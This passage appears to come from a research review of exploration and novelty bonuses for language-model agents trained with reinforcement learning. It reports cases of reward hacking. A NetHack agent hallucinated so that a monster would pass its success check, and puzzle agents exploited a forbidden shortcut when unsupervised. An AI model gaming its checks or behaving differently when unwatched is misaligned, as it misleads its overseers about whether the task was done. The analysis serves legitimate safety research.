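A developer can avoid setting a weight by giving exploration its own attempts, as Ye and colleagues did with one exploration attempt for every five task attempts. Training then compares exploration attempts only on coverage and task attempts only on success, so the developer doesn't have to decide how many discoveries are worth one completed task. However, the agent gets less practice on the task, and the developer has to tune the share of exploration attempts instead of a weight.

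### The guarantee that ordinary bonuses lack

There is a way to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered extra rewards of the form

$$F(s, s') = \rho\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\Phi$, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state, and $\rho$ is the discount factor. They proved that adding such a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential. They also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change can make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

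In the mug task, suppose the potential is 0.3 while the agent holds the mug and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Picking up the mug pays 0.3 and putting it down costs 0.3, so the agent gains nothing by doing both repeatedly. Over a whole episode of $N$ steps the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

$$\rho^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can influence which state it ends in, but not which one it starts in. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) explains that the remaining term, which comes from the final state's potential, can alter the best policy, and that the usual fix is to set that potential to zero.

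A novelty bonus does not fit this form. The agent earns a reward for its first visit to a room and loses none when it leaves, so walking in a circle can produce a net gain in reward, which is impossible with a potential over the environment's states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about count bonuses, prediction-error curiosity and random network distillation, and warns that any of them can lead the agent to favour novelty over finishing the task. According to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), two bonuses that reset after each episode also lack the guarantee.

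If the potential may depend on the agent's history, the bonus comes much closer to meeting the conditions for the guarantee. Suppose the potential is $\gamma$ times the number of distinct observations so far, again without discounting. Each new observation then raises it by $\gamma$, which is exactly the bonus. The guarantee still fails because the agent keeps its accumulated bonus when the episode ends. If the program instead subtracts that total at the last step, the successes after 12 and 48 steps both earn 1.00.

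Forbes and colleagues proved that this correction preserves the optimal policies for any bonus that does not depend on the agent's future actions. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) later extended the approach to a more general family of corrections.

The test of the corrected bonus used a small grid world, where an agent trained with PPO had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus was a constant divided by the number of visits to the state in that episode. With the largest constant, an agent given the ordinary bonus settled at 62.0 steps per episode, while one given the corrected bonus settled at 51.2 and learned in about a fifth of the time. An agent without a bonus almost never reached the goal.

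Taking back the whole bonus at the last step heavily penalizes the step where the agent reaches the goal. The successful version therefore also subtracted the average bonus from every earlier step, so that the final correction was close to zero on average. Without this adjustment, the correction did no better than having no bonus.

If GRPO scores each of a language-model agent's attempts by its total reward, adding a bonus and later subtracting all of it leaves the total unchanged, so the bonus has no effect. This correction can help only when training gives credit to individual steps, as PPO does.

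A guarantee about the best policy does not ensure that training will find it. The prediction reward that made the ALFWorld agents collapse resembled potential-based shaping, and its total over an episode could never exceed its small weight. The theorem that such shaping preserves the best policy did not strictly apply, because the potential depended on the model's own predictions. But the collapse came from how GRPO scaled individual steps, which the theorem does not cover.

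The duplicate-observation penalty has no guarantee either, since its total depends on the route the agent takes.

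## Judging whether the bonus helped

No theorem guarantees that a novelty bonus or a repetition penalty leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so the case for either rests on experiments. These give good evidence that penalizing repeats speeds up early learning in ALFWorld. The larger claims mostly come from comparisons that changed several things at once, and papers on methods that count nothing report gains of similar size.

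### What changed besides the bonus

The duplicate-observation penalty has had the cleanest test. Dupty and colleagues changed only the penalty, and success in familiar rooms was about 19 points higher with it. With 128 episodes per agent, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so luck in the test games is unlikely to explain it. Luck in training is harder to rule out because there was only one training run per setting. In *RetroAgent*, three runs of plain GRPO on ALFWorld had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and runs that are still improving quickly may differ by more.

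The comparison also stopped at 100 steps, while the main agent trained for 300. On separate validation games, the penalized agent had reached 57% by step 100 and the unpenalized agent 45%. The unpenalized agent had climbed from 28% to 45% over the previous 50 steps, so at that pace it was about 35 steps behind. It might have caught up by step 300 or levelled off lower. There is no such comparison for WebShop.

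The headline figure of 54.4% for plain PPO isn't enough to judge whether the bonus helped, because it comes from another paper, and borrowed baselines can be far off. *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports 64.6% for PPO on the same benchmark with a model of the same size. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) quotes 53.4% for GiGPO on ScienceWorld, while its own runs of plain GRPO with a model of the same size peaked at 93.8% on average. GiGPO refines GRPO, so a gap that large almost certainly reflects different training setups.

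For EMPO², the evidence is thinner still, since only one ScienceWorld task isolates the bonus.

### Two sets of figures for the same comparison

A paper's figures are also worth checking against one another. Dupty and colleagues, for example, compare their agent with GiGPO in ALFWorld in both the main text and the appendix.

| | GiGPO, main text | GiGPO, appendix | With penalty, main text | With penalty, appendix |
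|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 32.3 | 14.7 | 22.0 | 12.5 |
| Repetitive steps | 45.3% | 16.7% | 11.5% | 8.7% |
| Invalid actions | 4.1% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

Different definitions explain some of this discrepancy. In the main text, a step is repetitive if either its action or its observation has occurred before, while in the appendix only observations count. The main text also counts badly formatted actions as invalid. But neither difference affects episode length, and the paper doesn't explain why episodes are about twice as long in one table as in the other.

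The appendix figures fit the success rates reported with them. GiGPO succeeded in 89.1% of those episodes, and if every failure used all 50 steps, its successes took about ten steps each. If successes also took that long in the main-text results, the average of 32.3 steps there would mean that GiGPO failed more than half the time. The same calculation gives a failure rate of 29% for the penalized agent. Partly trained agents fail that often, so the main-text figures may be averages over training, though the paper does not say so.

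The discrepancy matters because the fall in repetition from 45.3% to 11.5% is the most striking sign that the penalty changes how a fully trained agent explores. In the appendix, repetition also falls, but only from 16.7% to 8.7%, and the comparison of invalid actions is reversed.

### Where the WebShop gain could have come from

In WebShop, the penalized agent's success rate was 13 points higher than GiGPO's, though it repeated itself almost as often (40.8% of steps against 43.3%). Its episodes averaged 5.2 steps and GiGPO's 5.5, so the penalized agent took about 2.1 repetitive steps per episode and GiGPO about 2.4. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the penalty works by reducing repetition, since success should then rise most where repetition falls most.

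A third of a step per episode can hardly explain 13 points. The time saved can hardly explain them either, because the limit is 15 steps and an agent that averages five rarely reaches it. WebShop agents usually fail by buying the wrong thing, not by running out of steps as they do in ALFWorld.

The repetition and success figures also come from different GiGPO agents. Dupty and colleagues measured repetition in their own agent but took the success rate from the original GiGPO paper. They do not report their own agent's WebShop success rate, so part of the 13 points may come from a difference in setup. Changes unrelated to novelty can produce gains of this size. In *RetroAgent*, a different way of adding up the task reward raised GRPO's WebShop success by 7.8 points before the researchers introduced any intrinsic reward.

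### Scores that repeat the reward

Training usually raises whatever it rewards, so a rise in the rewarded quantity shows only that the training worked. This weakness applies to the diversity scores for ScreenExplorer, the new-code scores for JAMEL, and the duplicate rate of an agent trained to avoid duplicates.

A result that isn't part of the reward is more informative. For the penalty, this is task success, along with how often the agent saw the object it needed. For Ye and colleagues' coverage training, it is success on tasks with no exploration phase. ScreenExplorer and JAMEL have no comparable result, so it is unknown whether their exploration helps with anything else.

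### Keeping randomness within a band

Several methods try to improve exploration without deciding what counts as a new state. They are natural competitors to a novelty bonus because they keep no visit counts, so a changing clock or rotating advertisement can't cause a familiar page to be counted as new.

One of them controls the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Xu and colleagues observed that when they trained agents with PPO on long tasks, entropy swung up and down while the reward stagnated. Their method, EPO, adds an ordinary entropy bonus, averaged over every turn of an attempt, and then penalizes any token whose entropy $H$ leaves a band around the average $\bar H$ from earlier training:

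$$\max(0,\; \kappa_l \bar H - H) + \max(0,\; H - \kappa_r \bar H)$$

Here $\kappa_l$ and $\kappa_r$ set the lower and upper edges of the band. The first term applies when the model is too certain and the second when it is too random. The penalty starts at double strength and weakens as training goes on.

The success rates below are averages after training had settled, over three random seeds.

| Benchmark and model size | Method | Without EPO | With EPO |
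|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, 7 billion | PPO | 38.4% | 96.8% |
| ScienceWorld, 7 billion | GRPO | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| ALFWorld, 3 billion | PPO | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| ALFWorld, 3 billion | GRPO | 63.3% | 75.8% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 152% is the relative gain in the first row. Adding EPO to GRPO on the same benchmark improves the result by 2.7%. Most of the large gain therefore comes from stabilizing the PPO baseline, though PPO with EPO still finished 15 points above plain GRPO. The band clearly matters, because PPO with the entropy bonus alone levelled off at 50% to 60% on ScienceWorld.

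It is less clear whether EPO improves exploration of the environment. Xu and colleagues measured entropy and success, but not how many places the agents reached or how many observations they saw. Steadier training could explain the results without any change in what the agents saw.

### Paying an early attempt for a later success

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, let the task reward itself pay for exploration. In their method, LaMer, an agent gets up to three successive attempts at the same task. After each failure it writes a reflection, which goes into its prompt for the next attempt together with a record of the earlier ones. An action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ gets credit for its own attempt and for later ones:

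$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \eta^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from that step to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole reward of a later attempt $m$, and $\eta$ is 0.6. If the first attempt fails but the second succeeds, the actions in the first earn 0.6 of the second attempt's reward. If only the third succeeds, they earn 0.36. An agent can thus earn reward for opening cupboards that turn out to be empty, provided the knowledge helps it later.

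The table gives the share of WebShop tasks that each agent solved within one, two and three attempts. It includes results from *RetroAgent*, which used a larger and older model.

| Agent | Model | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Qwen3-4B | 72.9% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GiGPO | Qwen3-4B | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| LaMer | Qwen3-4B | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| GRPO, in *RetroAgent* | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% | 87.8% | 97.1% |
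| RetroAgent | Qwen2.5-7B | 82.3% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt but much better by the third. This is expected, because LaMer is trained for success over three attempts and the other methods for success in one. GiGPO would be the better choice here for an agent that gets only one try, for example because a purchase is final.

The fourth row casts doubt on how much of LaMer's gain requires special training. If every task had a 66.9% chance of success at each attempt, two independent attempts would solve 89.0% of tasks and three would solve 96.4%. The GRPO agent in that row came very close to both figures. The GRPO agent in the first row gained almost nothing from two more attempts, as if it had made nearly the same choices each time. Different sampling temperatures during testing could explain the difference. If so, making an ordinary agent's choices a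 little more random on its second attempt might recover much of the benefit, but neither paper tests this.

LaMer's results in other games are more convincing. In Minesweeper, it rose from 44.1% at the first attempt to 74.4% by the third, while GiGPO rose from 52.0% to 55.1%. On two types of ALFWorld task left out of training, LaMer reached 81.0% and 50.2%, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same number of attempts per update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts must run one after another.

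The headline numbers need checking against the results. On the third attempt, LaMer led the next-best method by 14 points in WebShop and 19 in Minesweeper, but the abstract swaps the two figures. An anonymous version submitted for peer review, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026), reports the same success rates but claims a lead of more than 20 points in both.

### Acting before reasoning

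Agents usually write reasoning before each action. Zhang and Zhang found that this makes the action more predictable, because the reasoning often already states the action. They measured the entropy of the action alone and found that it was generally lower with the reasoning in context than without it.

The ActRe method has two stages. In the first, the agent writes its action and only then a justification, with extra randomness at the words where the choice of action branches. In the second, it goes back to reasoning before acting, as it does in testing and use. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ALFWorld success rose from 73% with GRPO to 83%, and WebShop success from 57% to 64%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the rates rose from 78% to 86% and from 65% to 69%. The paper gives no spread across random seeds.

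The main comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, dropping the reasoning altogether, but an earlier table in the same paper has those results. GRPO without reasoning reached 83.6% in ALFWorld with the small model and 86.8% with the large one, slightly above ActRe both times. In WebShop it reached 62.8% and 72.9%, a little below ActRe with the small model and above it with the large one. The two-stage method therefore has no clear advantage over a change that takes much less compute. Zhang and Zhang say that keeping the reasoning helps on unseen tasks, which would be a good reason to prefer ActRe, but they give no separate results for such tasks.

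In a comparison with ActRe, an ordinary entropy bonus raised the small model's ALFWorld success from 73% to 78%. Any novelty bonus should also have to beat 78%.

### RetroAgent, part by part

*RetroAgent* is a mixed case. After each attempt, the agent estimates what share of the subtasks it completed and writes down a lesson. The estimate $\phi$ produces an intrinsic reward of

$$\max(0,\; \phi - \Phi)$$

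where $\Phi$ is the best average success rate that any earlier group of attempts reached on the same task. This pays for progress and not for novelty.

The paper separates the effects of its components more carefully than most papers do. The table shows success rates in WebShop, with the standard deviation over three runs. Every row after the first uses discounted returns.

| Training | Success rate |
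|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9% ± 1.2 |
| GRPO with discounted returns | 74.7% ± 2.7 |
| With the progress reward | 79.7% ± 3.1 |
| With lessons, chosen by similarity | 70.1% ± 5.5 |
| With lessons, chosen by similarity and past usefulness | 69.5% ± 8.7 |
| With lessons, choice also based on a count | 78.6% ± 1.6 |
| With both, reflection not trained | 78.9% ± 3.6 |
| With both, reflection trained | 82.3% ± 1.6 |

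About half of the total 15.4-point gain comes from the second row, which involves no intrinsic feedback. The paper defines the discounted return as the sum of the attempt's final reward over every step, with later steps counting for less. A longer success therefore scores higher than a shorter one. With a discount of 0.95 per step, a ten-step success totals 8.0 times the reward and a five-step success 4.5 times. In a shop, this may encourage the agent to look at more products before it buys, much as a bonus for new pages would.

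The progress reward added another 5 points. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because there were only three runs with the reward and three without, with standard deviations of about 3. A version that replaced the agent's estimate with plain success or failure reached only 75.0%, so any benefit comes from the partial credit.

A count does appear in RetroAgent, but it counts lessons. The program scores each stored lesson partly by its similarity to the current task and partly by

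$$u + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $u$ is the lesson's past usefulness, $n$ is how often the program has retrieved it, and $N$ is the total number of retrievals. A lesson that the program has rarely tried gets a higher score, on the same principle as the classical count bonus. Without the count term, the program kept returning to a few lessons, and the agent did worse on average than with no lessons at all. Counting is easy here because each lesson is a separate entry in a list, so the program never has to decide whether two of them are the same.

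The trained agent's successful attempts were also more varied than those of plain GRPO. Their Vendi score, roughly the effective number of different attempts in a set, was 2.20, compared with 1.85. But the paper gives no score for GRPO with discounted returns, so it is unclear whether the intrinsic feedback produced the increase.

The choice of model also affects the result. With Llama 3.1 8B, the full method reached 80.5% in WebShop and GiGPO reached 77.7%, a difference within the variation between runs. The version with untrained reflection reached only 71.9%.

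### Why the papers do not produce a ranking

Final success rates from different papers are a poor basis for picking the best method, because the baselines differ by about as much as the reported gains. Plain GRPO scores 57% in WebShop in one of these papers, 67% in another and 73% in a third. The highest score comes from a model with 4 billion parameters, not the larger one with 7 billion.

*RetroAgent* includes its own run of LaMer, which solved 61.7% of WebShop tasks with Qwen2.5-7B and 70.3% with Llama. Otherwise, these methods have hardly been compared with each other. A direct comparison would train the same model separately with the duplicate penalty, a count bonus, entropy control and cross-attempt training, using the same number of environment steps and several seeds for each. Until someone runs that experiment, there is no good evidence that counting states works better than the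 alternatives.

### What a study should report

A study of a novelty bonus should report at least the following:

- A run with only the bonus switched off, trained for as long as the main run, on every benchmark in the headline results.
- At least three training runs per setting, with their spread, and the number of test episodes.
- Task success, plus some measure of exploration that the bonus does not reward directly.
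- The exact rule for what counts as new, whether it resets after each episode, and how often it errs on a sample of pages that people have checked.
- The size of the bonus relative to the reward for success, its typical total per episode, and whether GRPO's division by the standard deviation includes it.
- A cheap rival, such as an ordinary entropy bonus or no written reasoning, and a random reward with the same variance as the bonus.
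- Success at the first attempt as well as after several, with the same number of attempts and the same sampling temperature for every method.
- The cost in environment steps and training time.

None of the studies in this section reports all of these. The first item would be the most useful, because it would show whether the penalty raises final success or only lets the agent reach the same level sooner.

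### From small models to frontier agents

Most agents trained this way have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. Dupty and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may show fewer of the failures their penalty corrects.

The arithmetic of GRPO also suggests that a strong model has little use for a bonus that tells failures apart on household chores, because such a bonus matters most in groups where every attempt fails. Without training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeds on 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model on 16.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model from 2025, on 60.3%. If all tasks were equally hard, every attempt would fail in 72%, 23% and less than 0.1% of groups of eight, respectively.

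There is little direct evidence on the effect of model size. *RetroAgent* compared models of 7 and 14 billion parameters in WebShop. The larger model improved success by only 1.3 to 1.6 points, depending on the method, and the gaps between methods stayed about the same. ActRe's gain over GRPO was smaller with the larger model on both benchmarks, but single runs cannot establish a trend. Neither comparison included a model close to frontier size.

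Frontier agents also work on much harder tasks, where complete failure may be common again. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports that realistic tasks typically take 50 to 200 steps and give a reward only on completion. The WebShop episodes above took about five steps. The survey also describes interfaces that change whenever the developer updates them and that respond unpredictably because of network delays and partial page loading. Exact matching of observations, which worked well in ALFWorld, would fail on such interfaces. A bonus could therefore be more useful to a frontier agent than the ALFWorld figures suggest, but it would be much harder to compute.

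The failures may also have causes that a bonus for new observations does not address. In the tests with hidden rules, newer models often ran plenty of experiments but chose poor ones or could not apply what they learned.

Bonus sizes and group scores are calculated the same way for a model of any size, but gains in success rate on one model can't be assumed to hold for another. A developer would have to measure them again on their own agent.

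## Testing whether an agent seeks novelty for its own sake

A novelty bonus might also change what an agent does after it finishes its task. Suppose an agent has cooled the mug and put it in the coffee machine, and the kitchen has a cupboard it has never opened. If the agent opens the cupboard, it may be exploring for the task, perhaps because it isn't sure the task is complete. It may be exploring for the bonus, in which case it should stop once it can tell that new things no longer earn one. Or it may be seeking novelty for its own sake, having learned a preference for new things that remains even when they serve no task and earn no reward.

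Exploring for the bonus is hard to define because the reward is not part of the agent's input. The training program calculates the bonus and uses it to adjust the model. Switching off the bonus after training has no effect on behaviour, because the model has stopped changing. An agent can therefore explore for the bonus in two senses. During training, its exploration lasts only as long as the bonus reinforces it. After training, the agent may still recognize situations in which the bonus used to apply, such as a particular prompt, and explore only there.

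*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of the first sense. An agent learning to play Pokémon earned a reward for every screen unlike those it had stored. It soon left the opening room, but then stayed in a corner of the first town where animated water and flowers kept producing new screens, an instance of the noisy-TV problem. After the developer raised the novelty threshold so that the animations no longer earned a reward, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

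### Why the training reward does not settle the question

Different learned rules can produce the same behaviour in training. An ALFWorld agent with a novelty bonus could learn to prefer new things, to search until it finds the object, or never to issue the same command twice. All three rules earn the bonus. ALFWorld episodes also end at success, so training never shows what the agent would do if it had finished the task and a cupboard was still unopened.

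Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, show that good behaviour can be misleading. They tested language models on small text puzzles that have a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one puzzle, a tile may shut the agent down, and a safe agent does not avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden score of 41.3, about the highest possible, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. After the shutdown, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

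Training can reinforce such mistakes. In another puzzle, smaller models trained with GRPO learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode. They seem to have mistaken the water for the goal, and ending early let them avoid the penalty for each further step. Someone who saw only their routes might conclude that training had made them value entering the water for its own sake. A route through many new rooms is equally weak evidence that an agent seeks novelty for its own sake.

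### A stricter definition of curiosity

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents explore at random rather than out of curiosity. While an agent is running, its language model is a fixed function that maps text to next-token probabilities. Raising the temperature, sampling several answers or adding documents to the prompt changes how the program uses the function, but not the function itself.

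Amayuelas and colleagues list five commitments that a curious system must meet, with behavioural tests for four of them. The system may include a separate predictor or stored notes as well as the language model.

| Commitment | What the system must do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how the environment will respond to its actions, not what it will write itself | It makes a prediction before acting, and researchers score it against the response |
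| Update from interaction | Improve its predictions during the episode because of what it observes | After a chosen set of observations, its error on other responses falls more than that of an agent that did not receive them |
| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions | Among actions of similar value for the task, it prefers the more informative one, but not when researchers disable the internal signal |
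| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the observations have left its context | Its accuracy survives a context reset that keeps its stored notes, but not one that also erases them |
| Choose what to investigate | Find its own questions | None proposed |

The last commitment applies only in open-ended settings, where nobody has specified the problem. An agent studying a new material illustrates the others. If it were curious, it would predict the result of each possible experiment under each of its many hypotheses, then run the experiment that best tells the hypotheses apart, rather than test them in any order.

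Several methods described as curious fail this standard. CDE rewards answers to which the model assigns low probability, so it involves no prediction about an environment. A plain visit count would also fail, because it makes no predictions. *WorldLLM* meets the first four commitments, because its predictions about the plant-growing game determine what its player does next.

The act-to-learn test comes closest to detecting novelty seeking for its own sake, but it tests whether an agent acts in order to learn, which is different. It disables a signal inside the running system, such as an estimate of how much the agent would learn from each action. An agent trained with a bonus may have no such separate component to disable. It could also strongly prefer new pages and still meet none of the commitments, if it opened every unread page without predicting or learning anything.

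### Objections from in-context learning and fine-tuning

One objection is that language models already learn while they run. An agent's predictions improve as it reads more about an environment, although its weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that such in-context learning can meet the first two commitments, but reply that better predictions alone do not make an agent choose informative actions, and that the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context.

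Another objection is that reinforcement learning does change the weights in response to an environment. They reply that it does so between episodes, whereas curiosity has to operate when the agent chooses its next action.

This answer is weaker against agents trained to explore, because training can produce a fixed policy that uses everything the agent has seen during an episode to pick an informative next step. LaMer, which credits an early attempt for a later success, trains agents in roughly this way, and Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that such methods complicate their argument. They also write that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, one should conclude only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated". This conclusion is more cautious and better supported than their headline claim.

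### Using in-context learning to reward curiosity

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a frozen model's predictions can provide a curiosity reward. Ideally, the reward would be information gain, which is how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the environment's hidden rules. But the frozen model gives only probabilities for what comes next, not its beliefs about the rules.

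Their proposed reward measures how much an observation $s_t$ helps the model predict everything that follows:

$$r_t = \sum_{t' > t} \big[\log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t' \setminus t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the model's probability, $h_{t'}$ is the history before step $t'$, and $h_{t' \setminus t}$ is the same history with $s_t$ masked out. Suppose two observations follow $s_t$, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 with the full history, and 0.25 and 0.4 with $s_t$ masked out. Including $s_t$ doubles both probabilities, so the reward is $2 \ln 2$, or about 1.39.

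The reward differs from information gain in two ways. First, it misses anything an observation reveals about the rules that doesn't affect later observations, though this error vanishes as episodes get longer. Second, it counts improvements in prediction that don't come from learning the rules, and this error persists in longer episodes. For example, seeing a kitchen helps the agent predict that the next observation will also be of a kitchen, even if it has learned nothing about how the house works. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions can match information gain, on average, in every environment of this general kind.

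The second error disappears if the result of an action does not depend on the current state. This is true of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where feedback depends only on the guess and the secret code, but not of a website, where the result of a click depends on the page.

The proof does not cover environments without randomness, where a simpler reward works: surprise, $-\log \rho(s_t \mid h_t)$. For an ideal predictor, average surprise equals the information gain plus the environment's own randomness, so without randomness it is exactly the right reward. ALFWorld, unlike a news site, comes close to this case because its replies are fixed.

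The experiments fit the theory. The researchers trained policies to estimate a function from noisy measurements, to play Mastermind, and to discover how potions transform stones. In ordinary Mastermind, policies trained on surprise did about as well as those trained on the task reward. In the function task and in noisy versions of Mastermind and the potion game, they did worse than random choices. Policies trained on the masked reward did well in every setting. The predictors were small networks trained for each environment, and Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large pretrained models often give poorly calibrated probabilities.

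Training teaches these policies to gather information, and they can continue to do so in new environments with fixed weights and no further reward. But the policies had nothing else to do in these experiments, so the results do not show whether they would give anything up to learn more.

### Indirect evidence from trained agents

Most of the existing evidence is consistent with agents exploring to complete the task. With a duplicate-observation penalty, ALFWorld agents finish sooner, but in failed episodes they mostly keep finding new things until they run out of steps. An agent that strongly valued novelty would have reason to delay finishing. However, the penalty doesn't reward delay as a positive bonus does, so the shorter episodes reveal little about agents trained with a bonus. The failed episodes are no more informative, because an agent with an unfinished task still has good reason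 to explore.

Dupty and colleagues chose a penalty partly because they expected a strong incentive for novelty to lead agents to behave in varied but irrelevant ways, though they had not observed this.

The agents that Ye and colleagues trained only to explore also got better at tasks, but their prompt set exploration as the task. A better test would give these agents an ordinary task and count how often they leave the direct route to examine things they don't need.

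In the planted-solution experiments, Engländer and colleagues found that agents usually ignored the solutions they came across, which suggests that models are not strongly drawn to the unexpected to begin with. However, none of those agents is known to have trained with a novelty bonus. The coin-hunting networks of 2018 did train with one and kept their search habits afterwards, but they still had a coin to find, so they may not have been seeking novelty for its own sake.

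### What models choose when no goal is set

Several studies have given language models no task or let them choose their tasks. None compared models trained with and without a novelty bonus, but the studies give some idea of the existing behavior that a bonus would add to.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six commercial models three times each, for ten cycles per run. Each agent could store notes and send messages to a human operator. The agent set itself a project in seven of the 18 runs, ran experiments on its own thinking in four, and philosophized about its own nature in the other seven. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, while Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy.

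The prompt makes these results hard to interpret because each agent was told that it could do what it wanted, but also that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. One o3 run then adopted the objective to "build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", whose last two words come from the prompt. The agents also had nothing to explore beyond their own notes and the operator. Szeider lists only sampling temperatures of 0.2 or lower, which may partly explain why some models behaved so consistently.

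Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a directory of files and let it set its own tasks. It looked through the files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. When it chose its own tasks over many runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for perfect numbers, all common exercises in training data. Some of the repetition occurred because the agent often failed to record which tasks it had done. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it complied in the next run, but it did not save the request and soon lost it.

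In *Read and Ignore* (2026), agents received files from public-service settings. Over 93,594 turns, 84.1% of what they did counted as exploring the environment. But they spent 27.3% of all turns rereading files and only 7.9% reading the main records for the first time. Some rereading is unavoidable once an agent has read everything, so these shares may partly reflect how few files there were. With an open-ended prompt, 96.9% of agents read the records, but only 18.7% produced anything or chose a task. With an explicit task, 86.0% produced something, although only half had read the records. Counting all exploration would make the open-ended agents look very curious, but much of what they explored was already familiar.

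The most controlled comparison is *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026). In its game, a player chooses one of six potions, guesses its recipe of two or four ingredients, and learns whether the guess was right. After 144 free choices, a surprise test covers every potion. Nobody pays the player for learning more recipes, so moving on to an unsolved potion is roughly what we would expect from a player who prefers novelty.

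The 175 human participants spread their choices widely. They guessed correctly 40% of the time during the free choices and 64% in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the free choices but dropped sharply in the test, because they tended to find one easy recipe and repeat it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, learned nearly every recipe, and when the researchers had it reason step by step, it repeated potions less often than people did. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort, which may have hurt its performance, though reasoning prompts did not change its choice of goals much.

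Without a bonus, most of these models tend to favor familiar options. An agent that kept exploring after bonus training would probably have learned to do so from that training, but a researcher would still have to test the original model, since some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, explore more than others.

### The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

*Motif* (Klissarov et al., 2023) used a language model to guide exploration in the dungeon game NetHack. It used the model's judgments of what looked like progress as an intrinsic reward to train a separate agent to play. The agent's tasks included finding the Oracle, a character located somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent found the Oracle in 40% of attempts, while earlier methods had often failed.

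The agent stayed on the first level instead of going down to find the Oracle. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold and ate it. Eating a yellow mold makes the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the success check accepted it.

The agent exploited the check for success rather than the reward meant to guide its exploration. Klissarov and colleagues found that an agent trained on the guiding reward alone played more like a person, killing more monsters and surviving longer. The problem, which they call "misalignment by composition", appeared when they combined the guiding reward with the reward for success. They suspect that the guiding reward made the agent a better explorer, so it reached rare parts of the game.

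The agent ate the mold because doing so led to the task reward, not because it sought novelty for its own sake. The case suggests a different risk, that an agent that explores well will find more of the loopholes in its task reward.

More exploration does not reliably stop an agent from exploiting a loophole. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles, the agent can take a forbidden shortcut without punishment when its supervisor is away. A prompt to consider unexplored areas made the agent explore more at first, but the agent settled on the shortcut after finding it. A small entropy bonus made no difference, and a larger one made the model's output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao did not test a bonus for new observations.

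### A proposed experiment

No published study appears to test directly whether a novelty bonus teaches a language-model agent to seek novelty for its own sake. The act-to-learn test comes closest, but nobody seems to have run it on such an agent. The experiment described here is a proposal.

Researchers would train copies of one model on the same household tasks in three groups:

- The first group gets no bonus.
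- The second gets a novelty bonus in every episode, and the prompt doesn't mention it.
- The third gets the bonus in half its episodes, and a line in the prompt states whether new places score.

Every group also receives a small penalty for each step, so that all the agents learn to avoid wasting steps. Training episodes end at success, as in ALFWorld, so no agent practices what to do afterwards. The researchers would compare versions with equal success rates, because a more capable agent might behave differently for that reason alone.

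In the test, the episode continues after the agent has put the mug in the coffee machine. The agent reads that the task is complete, that it will still lose points for further steps, and that it can write "finish" to stop. The door to a room it has never entered is a few steps away. The table shows what each explanation predicts the agent will choose, and adds a fourth possibility, that the agent continues only out of habit.

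| Situation | For the task | For the bonus | For its own sake | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task unfinished, object still missing | Enters | Enters | Enters | Enters |
| Task finished, prompt states that new rooms score | Finishes | Enters | Enters | Enters |
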